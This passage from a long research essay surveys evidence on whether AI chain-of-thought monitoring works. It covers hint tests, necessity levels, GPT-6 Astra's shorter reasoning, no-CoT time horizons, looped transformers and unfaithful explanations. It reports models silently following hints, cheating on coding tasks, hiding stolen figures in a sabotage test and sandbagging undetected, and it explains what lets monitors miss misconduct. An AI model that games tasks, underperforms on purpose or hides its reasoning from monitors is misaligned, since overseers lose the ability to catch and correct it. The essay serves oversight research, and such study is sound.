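Writing down intermediate results removes this limit. The network works out 13 in one pass and writes it down. The next pass starts at the bottom layer with 13 already in the text, so it needs only 10 layers to reach 78, and the network can repeat this for as many steps as the problem requires. Later passes can also use the internal results of earlier ones, but only in layers above the one that produced them, so a calculation that relies on internal results alone must still finish by the top layer.

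Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 position paper, calls this good luck in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. Ten years ago, researchers expected AI agents to reason entirely in internal numbers, so overseers would have had only the agents' behaviour to judge. Transformers instead have to put long reasoning into text.

Practice can help a model overcome the limit. If it has seen the puzzle before, it may have memorized the answer, 78. With enough training on the rule, it might need only 5 layers per step, and all twelve steps would fit into one pass. It can also learn a shortcut. Suppose the rule is to double the number and subtract 1, starting from 3. Someone new to the problem will write 5, 9, 17 and so on up to 8,193. But each step doubles the amount by which the number exceeds 1, so the answer after twelve steps is 2 × 4,096 + 1, and calculating it this way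 takes far fewer dependent steps.

A model has none of these advantages with a procedure it has never practised, so it is more likely to need to write its reasoning down. But a new idea that takes only a few dependent steps can also fit into one forward pass, without being written down.

### Training the steps away

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber showed that a language model can learn through practice to do internally the steps it used to write out. They first trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers, to multiply by writing out the intermediate steps. As training continued, they gradually removed those steps from the examples until only the question and answer remained. The model could then multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. The same kind of model trained only on questions and answers could not get beyond four-digit numbers.

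The model still wrote the product digit by digit, so it had more than one forward pass to compute it. The training schedule was also artificial, because developers don't normally delete steps one by one. But the experiment shows how a model can stop writing down a procedure that a monitor could once read. At the start of training, a monitor could have checked every intermediate step. By the end, it could have checked only the product, although the model had become no worse at multiplying.

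### Hints that take work to decode

The same limit can protect overseers if misbehaviour takes more steps than fit into one pass. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued this in July 2025 in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguished between a CoT that rationalises an answer the model has already reached and one that does the computation. They attributed the well-known failures of monitoring to the first kind. For example, a model needs no reasoning to pick B if the prompt includes "the answer is B", so its CoT can contain some other reason for the choice.

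One experiment tested Gemini models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some prompts contained a simple hint that stated an answer, and others contained a complex hint that the model had to decode by calculation. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. Complex hints barely increased how often the models chose the hinted answer, and when the models did follow one, they decoded it openly in their chain of thought.

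In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot repeated the experiment with 11 models from six families. Dhoot tested each model on 60 questions that it answered correctly at least half the time without a hint. Without this restriction, a model that can't solve a question may guess the hinted answer. The restriction roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the answer in a complex hint.

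Every model silently followed simple hints more often than it chose the same answers without them. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest difference was 5 points, for Qwen3 32B. The original result therefore holds for models other than Gemini. But Dhoot cautions that there are two possible explanations for this pattern: the models may have been unable to decode the complex hints silently, or they may have been less inclined to follow a hint secretly once it made them reason.

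Dhoot measured the need for writing separately by comparing how often a model decoded hints when it could write a CoT and when it had to answer at once. The test used five kinds of coded hint, each at three levels of difficulty. In one hint, the model has to start with *x* = 3 and replace *x* three times with the remainder of 83*x* + 15 after division by 97, which gives 70, 5 and 42. Dividing 42 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C.

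Whether reasoning had to be written out depended on the model as well as the task. Almost all the models could solve short elimination puzzles without writing anything out, but OLMo 3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B could not. Most models needed a chain of thought for hints based on multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could use the hint without doing long multiplication internally. It asks only for the remainder when the product is divided by 4, which depends on the last two digits of each number. In 42,098 × 4,657, those digits are 98 and 57. They leave remainders of 2 and 1, and 2 × 1 = 2, so the answer is again option C. Dhoot found that accuracy without a CoT hardly changed as the numbers got longer, which fits this shortcut much better than full multiplication. If the models used it, they didn't have to write out their reasoning because they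 knew a common rule about remainders.

Yet models usually wrote out the decoding even when they could have skipped it. For every combination of model and hint, they mentioned the hint in at least 70% of the cases where they followed it, and they concealed it no more often when the need for a CoT was low. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that a model able to run a procedure silently will do so. Korbak and colleagues had distinguished between models writing out their reasoning because they need to and doing so from habit, and here habit was enough. Dhoot warns that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

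### Needed for what?

A CoT may also be necessary for an answer but omit what the monitor is looking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) divides necessity into four levels. The table applies them to a model that cheats on a programming task, based on an example in the paper's appendix.

| Level | What the model needs the CoT for | Example |
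|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task and the cheat are both simple, such as writing the expected test results into the program |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must reason to see that it can't do the task honestly, but the cheat itself is simple |
| 2 | Handling the property that the monitor looks for | The possibility of cheating influences the reasoning, but no part of the reasoning is mainly about it |
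| 3.*m* | At least *m* passes in a row that are mainly about that property | The model has to plan an elaborate cheat step by step |

In the first two rows, the model uses one of the best-known ways to cheat on a programming task. This cheat needs no plan, so the monitor may find nothing about it in the CoT even if the rest of the task takes pages of reasoning. A cheat the model has to invent is more likely to need a plan. For this kind of monitoring, how familiar the misconduct is may therefore matter more than how familiar the task is.

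Bürger and colleagues tested the lower levels with harmless classification tasks. In the main task, the model is given a thyroid patient's record, with 22 attributes such as age, sex and laboratory values, and chooses among 10 conditions. The monitor has to identify which attributes influenced the diagnosis.

To measure an attribute's effect, the researchers compared answers to the same record with and without it. Let *p*₁ be the share of correct diagnoses when the attribute is in the prompt and *p*₀ the share when it is not. At least a fraction

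R = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the correct answers with the attribute must have depended on it. If π is the share of those answers whose CoT uses the attribute as a reason, the monitorability score is π/R, with a maximum of 1.

Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Then R = 0.20/0.50 = 0.4, so sex influenced at least four in ten of the correct answers. If 10% of the CoTs use it as a reason, the score is 0.10/0.4 = 0.25.

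R is a minimum because an attribute may also influence answers that the model could have reached without it. For example, a laboratory value that raises accuracy from 50% to 100% gives R = 0.5, even if the model relies on it whenever it is available. A score below 1 therefore indicates a real failure, but there can also be failures when the score is 1.

The researchers calculated two versions of this score. M₀ covers every case in which the attribute raised the share of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points. M₁ covers only those in which the model also gave the correct answer less than 1% of the time without a CoT. In these cases the CoT can't be a rationalisation of an answer the model already had, so it meets the requirement for Level 1.

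For each record and attribute, they sampled up to 1,000 CoTs in each condition to choose the cases and a separate batch to score them. This avoids the problem in Xiong and colleagues' study, which used the same responses for both. A language model then judged whether each CoT used the attribute or merely repeated it from the prompt, and its judgments matched human labels about 94% of the time.

For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in the cases that counted towards M₁, and a field called "query on thyroxine" (thyroxine is a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. These percentages are averages over cases where the attribute had a clear effect, not over all the model's diagnoses. The CoTs almost never used either attribute as a reason, and both had scores near zero. On another medical task, with 48 possible diagnoses, the model also rarely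 mentioned the influence of age and sex.

Only a small part of sex's effect on the diagnosis seems to come from a last-moment adjustment after the model has worked through the laboratory values in its CoT. To test this, the researchers took CoTs written without the patient's sex in the prompt and found the point at which the model had settled on a diagnosis. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt, kept the CoT and its internal states fixed, and asked for an answer at that point. The answer shifted by about 7% of sex's full effect. For "query on thyroxine", the shift was about 14%.

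So most of the influence depends on changes in the CoT itself. The model writes somewhat different reasoning when it knows the patient's sex, but does not say that sex is the reason. Someone who compared many CoTs with and without the attribute could detect the difference, but a monitor that reads only one CoT cannot make that comparison. Bürger and colleagues therefore place these failures at Level 2 or above, without determining their cause. The model may have learned a statistical association between sex and diagnosis. Applying such an association takes no chain of dependent steps, so the model would not have to write it down.

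The study has important limits. Its largest model had 31 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved misconduct. It also didn't penalise false alarms, so a model that cited every attribute as a reason would get a perfect score. And an attribute can have a large total effect by tipping many close calls, without being among the main reasons for any one answer. Even so, near-zero scores in cases that required a CoT are hard to reconcile with the simple claim that necessary reasoning can be monitored.

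The results are compatible with those of Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, whose complex hints probably took many steps to decode. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at Level 3.*m* when *m* is large enough, unless training has made the model hide its reasoning or write it illegibly. Nobody yet knows which level the most dangerous kinds of misconduct would reach.

### Why GPT-6 Astra writes less

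Whether a given behaviour requires written reasoning also changes as models improve. A model may be able to form a plan in a single forward pass that its predecessor had to write out. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is the clearest case so far of a model that writes less and has become harder to monitor.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor that read only the CoT scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most CoT lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter CoTs, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also produced more empty or nearly empty CoTs. When both models used medium reasoning effort, the monitor scored lower on Astra in almost every test.

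When OpenAI compared longer CoTs of equal length, the gap largely closed on some tests, including one in which models try to complete a sabotage task unnoticed. It remained on a test of destructive actions and on one that measured whether a patient's stated opinion had influenced a medical answer. On these two tests, Astra's answers shifted with the change in the prompt, but its CoT gave reasons that seemed independent of that change. Longer reasoning did not fix this problem, which is similar to Qwen3's failure to mention the patient's sex.

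Some evidence moved from the CoT to the answer. A monitor with access to only actions and final outputs scored higher with Astra than with Sol. On two of the tests, it did so because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. On the sabotage test, part of the improvement came from Astra hiding stolen figures in more obvious places. But a monitor with access to everything, including the CoT, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, and this setup is closest to how OpenAI oversees the model.

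OpenAI concludes that Astra seems to have less "propensity and necessity" to put its reasoning into words. If a model could easily write its reasoning down but doesn't, developers may be able to get it to do so again. If it no longer needs to write out the steps, they can still ask for an explanation, but that explanation may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

When Astra did need to write its reasoning down, the reasoning was still visible. OpenAI gave it software tasks with secret mathematics problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to hide each numerical answer in its code. Sol almost completely failed some of these problems, though it could solve them when they were its main task. Astra solved them, but a monitor that read the CoT and the actions caught it every time. The monitor was told to look for irrelevant mathematics, which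 made detection easier, but the experiment still supports the prediction that long, demanding work is hard to hide.

### Half an hour of unwritten mathematics

No-CoT capability is what a model can do when it answers without writing any reasoning. One measure is the time horizon. Researchers estimate how long people take to solve each problem, then find the human solving time at which the model, answering immediately, succeeds on half the problems. In tests that OpenAI published with Astra, AISI estimated a horizon on competition mathematics of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol.

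AISI warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. A test is contaminated if its problems or answers were in the model's training data. Contamination is a source of error when measuring mathematical skill, but it is also the most extreme form of familiarity. A model that remembers a problem's answer doesn't need to write any steps, however long the problem would take a person. In the puzzle with a dozen calculations, for example, a model that remembered the final answer of 78 could skip all twelve.

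Gains from contamination matter less if the concern is misconduct that a model could work out for itself without writing, because a remembered answer, unlike a practised procedure, doesn't help with new problems. If memory explains most of the increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, Astra's ability to solve unseen problems without writing has grown much less than the figures suggest.

A second estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, covers a wider range of tasks. It gives results on 37 benchmarks when the model wrote no hidden reasoning. The table compares GPT-6 Astra's share of correct answers on some of these benchmarks with that of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

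| Task, answered without a CoT | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten dependent lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM1K) | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The first row is similar to the dozen calculations described earlier. Each lookup depends on the one before it. Astra completed chains of ten lookups without writing anything, so steps of this kind may no longer appear in the text a monitor reads.

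The rest of the table fits less well with the idea that practice decides what a model must write. Astra mostly failed at Sudoku and KenKen, even though both have standard methods that plenty of text explains, probably because a solution takes a long series of eliminations, more than one pass can hold. It solved over half of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, each of which has its own rule to infer from a few examples. Unless Astra had seen those puzzles before, it was doing something fairly novel without writing. The length of the chain of steps therefore seems to matter at least as much as its familiarity.

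This also makes a single time horizon hard to interpret. Among the individual benchmarks that could be assigned a horizon, the estimates ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in logs of an AI agent's actions. People need a long time to read such logs, but a network can process a whole log in parallel in one pass. A short puzzle can require more dependent steps than a task that takes people hours.

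Astra also scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which leaves little to fit a curve to. The best fit to the real short-answer tasks alone was 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. They think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. A commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail such tasks, and that the data support only a lower limit of roughly 8 minutes. That seems right, since the imaginary results largely determine the upper end. Even the 8-minute lower limit is well above the 3 minutes estimated for GPT-5.5.

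Other commenters disagreed about what such a horizon means for oversight. One argued that even 4 minutes of human-equivalent planning is enough for a model to consider escaping and pick harmless-looking actions that would help it prepare. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough to evade competent monitoring or plan an ambitious project. They disagree partly about whether a model can build on earlier hidden thoughts. It can do so to some extent through its internal states, but for a long plan it has to write something it can use later.

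In a further test, the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt as filler, and Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. Because the filler was already in the prompt, it could not carry results back to the network's first layer, but it gave the network more positions in which to calculate in parallel. Some of what a model gains from a long text may therefore come from the extra positions rather than the written steps, and the model would get that benefit even if a monitor could learn nothing from the text.

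### Better prediction and less writing

Astra's results are part of a longer trend, which OpenAI traced in its November study to several stages of model development. Models whose base model had lower perplexity were better at reasoning without a CoT, and some architecture changes also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could raise CoT controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its CoT contains.

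Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th one a probability of *p*_*i* before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ_*i* ln *p*_*i* ).

A model that gives each token in a text a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4 on that text, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the probability rises to 50%, the perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

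There is good reason to expect lower perplexity to improve no-CoT capability. In text prediction, the model gets one pass for each token, and people often leave out their working. A textbook may print a problem in one chapter and only its answer at the back. To predict the answer, the model must either remember it or work it out internally. Training therefore rewards unwritten computation long before the model learns to write a CoT.

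draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with the no-CoT capability of the models built from them. The post urges all the leading companies to publish both figures, as OpenAI has done. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing companies' models and setting shared safety standards. If the correlation holds, such a measure would also give overseers some warning that the next model will need to write less.

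This is probably the most serious evidence against the familiarity hypothesis, since perplexity comes close to measuring how familiar human writing is to a model, and models need the CoT less as perplexity falls. But perplexity is an average over a huge body of text, so this trend does not show that models stop writing out the procedures they know best. Larger models also tend to have both lower perplexity and more layers, and either could help them reason silently.

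Xiong and colleagues seemed to find the opposite: their models became easier to monitor as the models' own responses became more predictable. But those models were still writing out their reasoning, and better text prediction can let a model skip that step. Familiarity may therefore make reasoning easier to monitor while the model still writes out the procedure, but harder once the model can carry it out internally.

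OpenAI calls no-CoT capability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability. Dhoot's results show why, since a model may write out steps it could have skipped. Still, the weakening that Taylor and colleagues found in tests of unreleased models points in the same direction. Those tests followed up *Loss of Oversight*, AISI's May report on how the foundations of AI oversight might erode.

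### Recurrent depth

Developers can also increase no-CoT capability by having a network reuse some of its layers. An ordinary transformer runs the text through each layer once per pass. A transformer with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs the text through some layers several times before it writes a token. If the 60-layer network ran its text through 20 of its layers four times instead of once, each pass would have the depth of 120 layers, and the network could complete all twelve calculations in the earlier example without writing any of them.

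Around the time of Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model uses this technique. The report alarmed safety researchers because a developer could keep adding loops until the model did most of its reasoning in its internal states, which is called latent reasoning. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that Astra seemed to use only a limited amount of latent reasoning but that the natural next step would be to use more.

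Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought.

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives a broader explanation. Better text prediction has made models much smarter without written reasoning, and they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Models also now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the text they grade from the CoT they try to leave alone. This mixing affects how a model writes its reasoning, whether or not it needs to write it down.

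OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but its public evidence does not rule out a substantial role for recurrent depth. OpenAI's own November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a CoT. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, but explaining the fall from Sol to Astra requires knowing how much deeper Astra is than Sol. Even doubling the depth can matter if it lets a whole procedure fit into one pass.

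The figures that draganover wants companies to publish could help settle the dispute. Suppose earlier models without loops show a steady relationship between perplexity and no-CoT time horizon. If Astra fits that relationship, better prediction is enough to explain its horizon. If its horizon is much longer than expected from its perplexity, and contamination doesn't explain the gap, the architecture or some other part of training must have contributed. The cause matters in practice because OpenAI could build its next model without loops, but every developer is trying to make its models predict text better.

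## Readable steps that do not report what the model did

Even when a model writes out its steps, they may not be the steps it took. Its training text is full of worked solutions, which people write to teach or persuade rather than to record their own thinking. A model can learn from these how people explain a procedure without learning to carry it out the same way. This casts doubt on premise 3, that familiar wording gives a monitor the information it needs to detect errors and misconduct.

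### Adding 36 and 59

Even for a simple sum, a model's explanation can differ greatly from its computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Children learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The model instead used several paths at once. One path estimated the total at about 92. Another worked out the last digit, using something like a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

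When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic internally. The tracing method captures only part of a model's computation, so it can't rule out that the model also did some carrying.

The explanation describes a correct way to add, so someone who only wants to check the answer can use it. But it is a poor guide to how the model might fail, because a reader who believed it would expect carrying errors and would not think to test for errors caused by a bad estimate.

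But the model gave this explanation on request, after it had already answered 95, so the explanation could not have helped it reach that answer. A CoT comes before the answer. If the model had first written that 6 + 9 = 15 and that it was carrying 1, later forward passes could have used the carried 1 from the text, and the school method might really have produced the answer.

However, writing the steps first does not guarantee that the model carried them out. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it computing the square root of 64, as its CoT said. When it needed the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. If the user suggested a final answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it. In one case the suggested answer was 4 and the last step was to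 multiply by 5, so the model gave the cosine as 0.8. A monitor could check the cosine with a calculator, but it would have no reason to do so from the wording alone, because the steps look like ordinary mathematics.

### The wrong maze

If written steps help a model because of what they mean, a model trained on meaningless steps should do worse. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a log of a search through it and the correct path.

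The logs came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of squares it could explore and always picks the one with the lowest value of

*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is the number of moves that would remain if there were no walls. The log records each square that the algorithm adds to the list or finishes exploring. A program can check every entry, which is not possible for a CoT in English.

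The researchers trained other models on the same mazes and paths but swapped the logs, so that each log described a search through a different maze. The table shows results on new mazes of the kind used in training.

| Mazes | Training logs | Correct paths | Valid logs among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
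| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

The models that learned from the wrong logs did at least as well as the others, and much better on mazes with loops. The logs still helped in some way, since a model trained with no logs solved only 10% of the loop-free mazes. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the logs, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as they swapped more. They concluded that the logs' consistency matters more than their meaning. The extra tokens may also have given the models more room to compute, as the filler numbers seemed to do for GPT-6 Astra.

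A reader who knew A\* would find nothing odd in a swapped log unless they compared it with the maze, which would soon show the search going through walls. The familiar format helps a monitor here only if the monitor also checks the content against the problem.

Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the logs more valid. For the model trained on correct logs of mazes with loops, it raised solution accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the corresponding model on mazes without loops, that share stayed at around 97% to 98%.

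One further result supports the familiarity hypothesis. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens and also tested it on mazes whose correct logs were shorter or longer than that. Of the model's correct answers, 88% had valid logs when the correct log's length was within the training range, but only 52% did when it was 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Length alone explains part of this drop, because a single bad entry makes the whole log invalid, but if the risk of error per token had stayed the same, roughly three-quarters of the longest logs would still have been valid. The model therefore followed the procedure less reliably when logs were longer than those it was trained on, even when it found a correct path.

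These were small models that used an artificial language, and no developer deliberately trains a model on the wrong reasoning. The researchers got largely consistent results when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on ordinary text. The same group reports in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that models also did better at answering questions after fine-tuning on incorrect steps than on correct ones. This work shows that a model can benefit from writing steps that don't describe a solution. It does not show how often large models do so in English, and models had to decode the complex hints in writing, which is evidence that some CoTs help produce the answer.

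### What people find clear

People may also prefer the wrong explanations. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, fine-tuned four small models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. They used four kinds of reasoning as training material:

- DeepSeek-R1's own CoTs
- another model's short summaries of those CoTs
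- that model's explanations of the answers, written afterwards
- correct steps that a program had assembled from the facts in each passage, taken from an earlier study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025)

R1's chains of thought produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models. The researchers then showed examples to 100 people, 25 for each kind of reasoning, and had them rate statements about the examples from 1 to 5.

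| Statement | R1's CoT | Summary | Later explanation | Program's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| The reasoning fits the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| The task was mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The program's steps were the easiest to follow but among the least useful for training. R1's CoTs were also much longer, and their length, rather than their wording, may have made them tiring to read and useful for training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that clarity itself makes reasoning less useful to a model.

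Participants also rated whether the reasoning helped them understand why the model had reached its conclusion, and the program's steps scored 4.86, the highest rating in the study. An ordinary program had produced these steps by picking out the relevant facts. No model had reasoned that way, but people took the steps for a good account of a model's thinking.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested people's understanding more directly. They measured which steps in a CoT influenced later ones and asked participants to identify them. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

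### Which steps matter

AI readers have similar trouble. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. The model wrote that it may have made an error in setting up the problem and later, in almost the same words, that it may have put point A in the wrong place. The first remark did not change the model's chance of reaching the answer it finally gave, but the second led to a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

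To measure this, the researchers stopped the CoT after every step and had the model continue from there 50 times. Let V(*s*) be the probability that the model reaches its original answer from the text so far, *s*, and Q(*s*, *a*) the probability once it has also written the next step, *a*. The importance of the step, or its advantage, is

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*).

For the remark about point A, the difference is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it raised or lowered the probability by more than 0.1. In the smallest model they tested, only about 2% of steps qualified.

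They then asked language models to find these consequential steps by reading the CoT. The score, from 0 to 1, reflects what share of the steps a reader flags are consequential as it flags more steps. Flagging steps at random would score about 0.02, and noise in the measurements would limit even a perfect reader to about 0.5 to 0.6. The best model without special training reached about a ninth of that maximum on one set of problems and about a sixth on another.

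Training readers on the measurements helped, but mostly when the CoT led to a wrong answer. On the main set of problems, trained readers scored 0.28 to 0.30 for wrong answers, about half the ceiling, and no more than 0.10 for correct ones. The researchers point out that part of this difference may be spurious, because the consequential step before a wrong answer is often the statement of that answer, which is easy to spot. A monitor looking for the idea that made a new solution possible would be reading a CoT that led to a correct answer, where these readers did worse.

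Consequential steps were also less common on easier sets of problems, which are probably better represented in training data. Almost every CoT on recent competition mathematics had at least one, but fewer did on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. A step can have an advantage of zero and still be necessary, so this pattern doesn't establish that models make little use of the CoT when the procedure is familiar. Suppose a model always counts the days from 3 March to 20 May by adding 28, 30 and 20. If researchers stop it just before the addition, it will write the same addition again and reach the same answer. The step has an advantage of zero because the model was certain to write it, even if the answer depends on it. We would expect low advantage from any well-practised procedure, whether or not the model uses the text to reach its answer.

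Du and colleagues also ran a hint test, in which they gave a small model stories whose narrators most readers had judged to be in the wrong. Some prompts included a hint that the narrator was not in the wrong. The model's answer was "not in the wrong" 95% of the time with the hint and 37% without it. The share of CoTs with a consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it, because the hint had usually determined the answer before the model wrote anything. A CoT without such a step can still pass an ordinary hint test by mentioning the hint.

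### Thinking and visible answers

Many companies hide the CoT, so outside researchers sometimes ask a model to reason in its visible answer and study that instead. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compares hidden and visible reasoning in six models. The two differed in a few recurring features, including how much the model talked to itself, checked its work, went back to try something else, and signposted its structure, for example by announcing each stage of the argument. For some models, one or two of these features were enough to tell hidden from visible reasoning more than 90% of the time. The gap was wider on harder problems and when the reasoning changed the final answer.

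The visible reasoning was less reliable for monitoring than the hidden CoT. In one test, models tried to underperform without being detected, while aware that they were being monitored. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 47% of the time when it reasoned in its visible answer and 8% when it reasoned in its hidden CoT, mainly because the visible reasoning left out statements of intent.

This comparison cannot show whether orderly structure itself makes reasoning harder to monitor, because visible and hidden reasoning differ in several ways. Researchers could test this by adding or removing headings and transitions in the same CoTs, without changing the content, and comparing how well a monitor detects misconduct in each version. If the monitor missed more misconduct in the tidier version, the structure would be making detection harder; otherwise, the problem would lie entirely in the missing statements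 of intent.

Another reason to give little weight to structure in visible answers is that models can easily change it. In *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025), models told to use a certain format or avoid certain words almost always complied in their visible reasoning, but did so much less reliably in their hidden CoTs. Numbered steps in a visible answer may therefore reflect only instructions or training to use them.

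### Enough to predict behaviour

Defenders of CoT monitoring reply that it doesn't require a faithful report of the model's reasoning. METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that requiring a CoT to always reflect every step of that reasoning sets a very high bar, which most safety analyses may not need. METR prefers to think of the CoT as a scratchpad that the model uses for tasks that require planning or remembering intermediate results. Korbak and colleagues likewise wrote that the CoT could be a valuable extra layer of safety even if it doesn't fully represent the model's reasoning. Schulz adds that hidden reasoning is acceptable if it concerns only harmless tasks.

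*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a CoT as possibly one narrative path through a model's distributed computation, and notes that any such narrative simplifies parallel processes into a sequence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) starts from a similar observation but argues that omitting a hint is not enough to make a CoT unfaithful, since no step-by-step text could include everything. They disagree about how much an account can leave out and still be an explanation. A monitor can avoid this dispute if it is used for a narrower task, such as checking an answer. For the sum 36 + 59, the school method is a wrong account of the model's computation, but it works for checking whether the answer is 95.

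The reply works only if someone has tested the monitor on the question at hand. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Sichao Li and colleagues argue that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or the reverse. In their study of security reasoning, a panel of language models judged a model's analyses of possible flaws in computer code, and failed for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The researchers found an internal pattern associated with the model identifying a flaw. When they suppressed it, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the written step corresponded to something that affected the answer. Yet the panel graded only 42% of the analyses correctly, while calling them all correct would have scored 53%.

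It mostly erred by accepting incorrect analyses. Across three models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. The whole panel accepted one analysis that two human reviewers rejected. In it, the model wrote that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language, would make a program reserve too little memory. Many real vulnerability reports make a similar claim. But here the command that measures the text and the ones that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the copies fit in the reserved memory.

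In a second experiment, researchers told a model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. In all 22 cases, a monitor correctly identified whether the model had switched to that answer. But a rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success is little evidence about the CoT. The researchers tried seven times to find a compact mechanism inside the model that controlled the switch, and failed each time, so it remains unknown whether the CoTs accurately described the expert's influence.

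Li and colleagues propose that researchers state which links between computation, text, answer and monitor they have tested and which they assume. On their evidence, a university could use the monitor to flag answers influenced by authority in cases like those tested, but should not show students the CoT as an account of how the model reached its answer. Better monitors would change the results on security, but researchers would still need separate evidence of faithfulness because a monitor can succeed using only the answer. The proposal is sensible, though it requires evidence about faithfulness only when someone makes a claim about it, so a developer that just wants to catch cheating only needs to test the monitor on cheating.

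### How much a familiar look is worth

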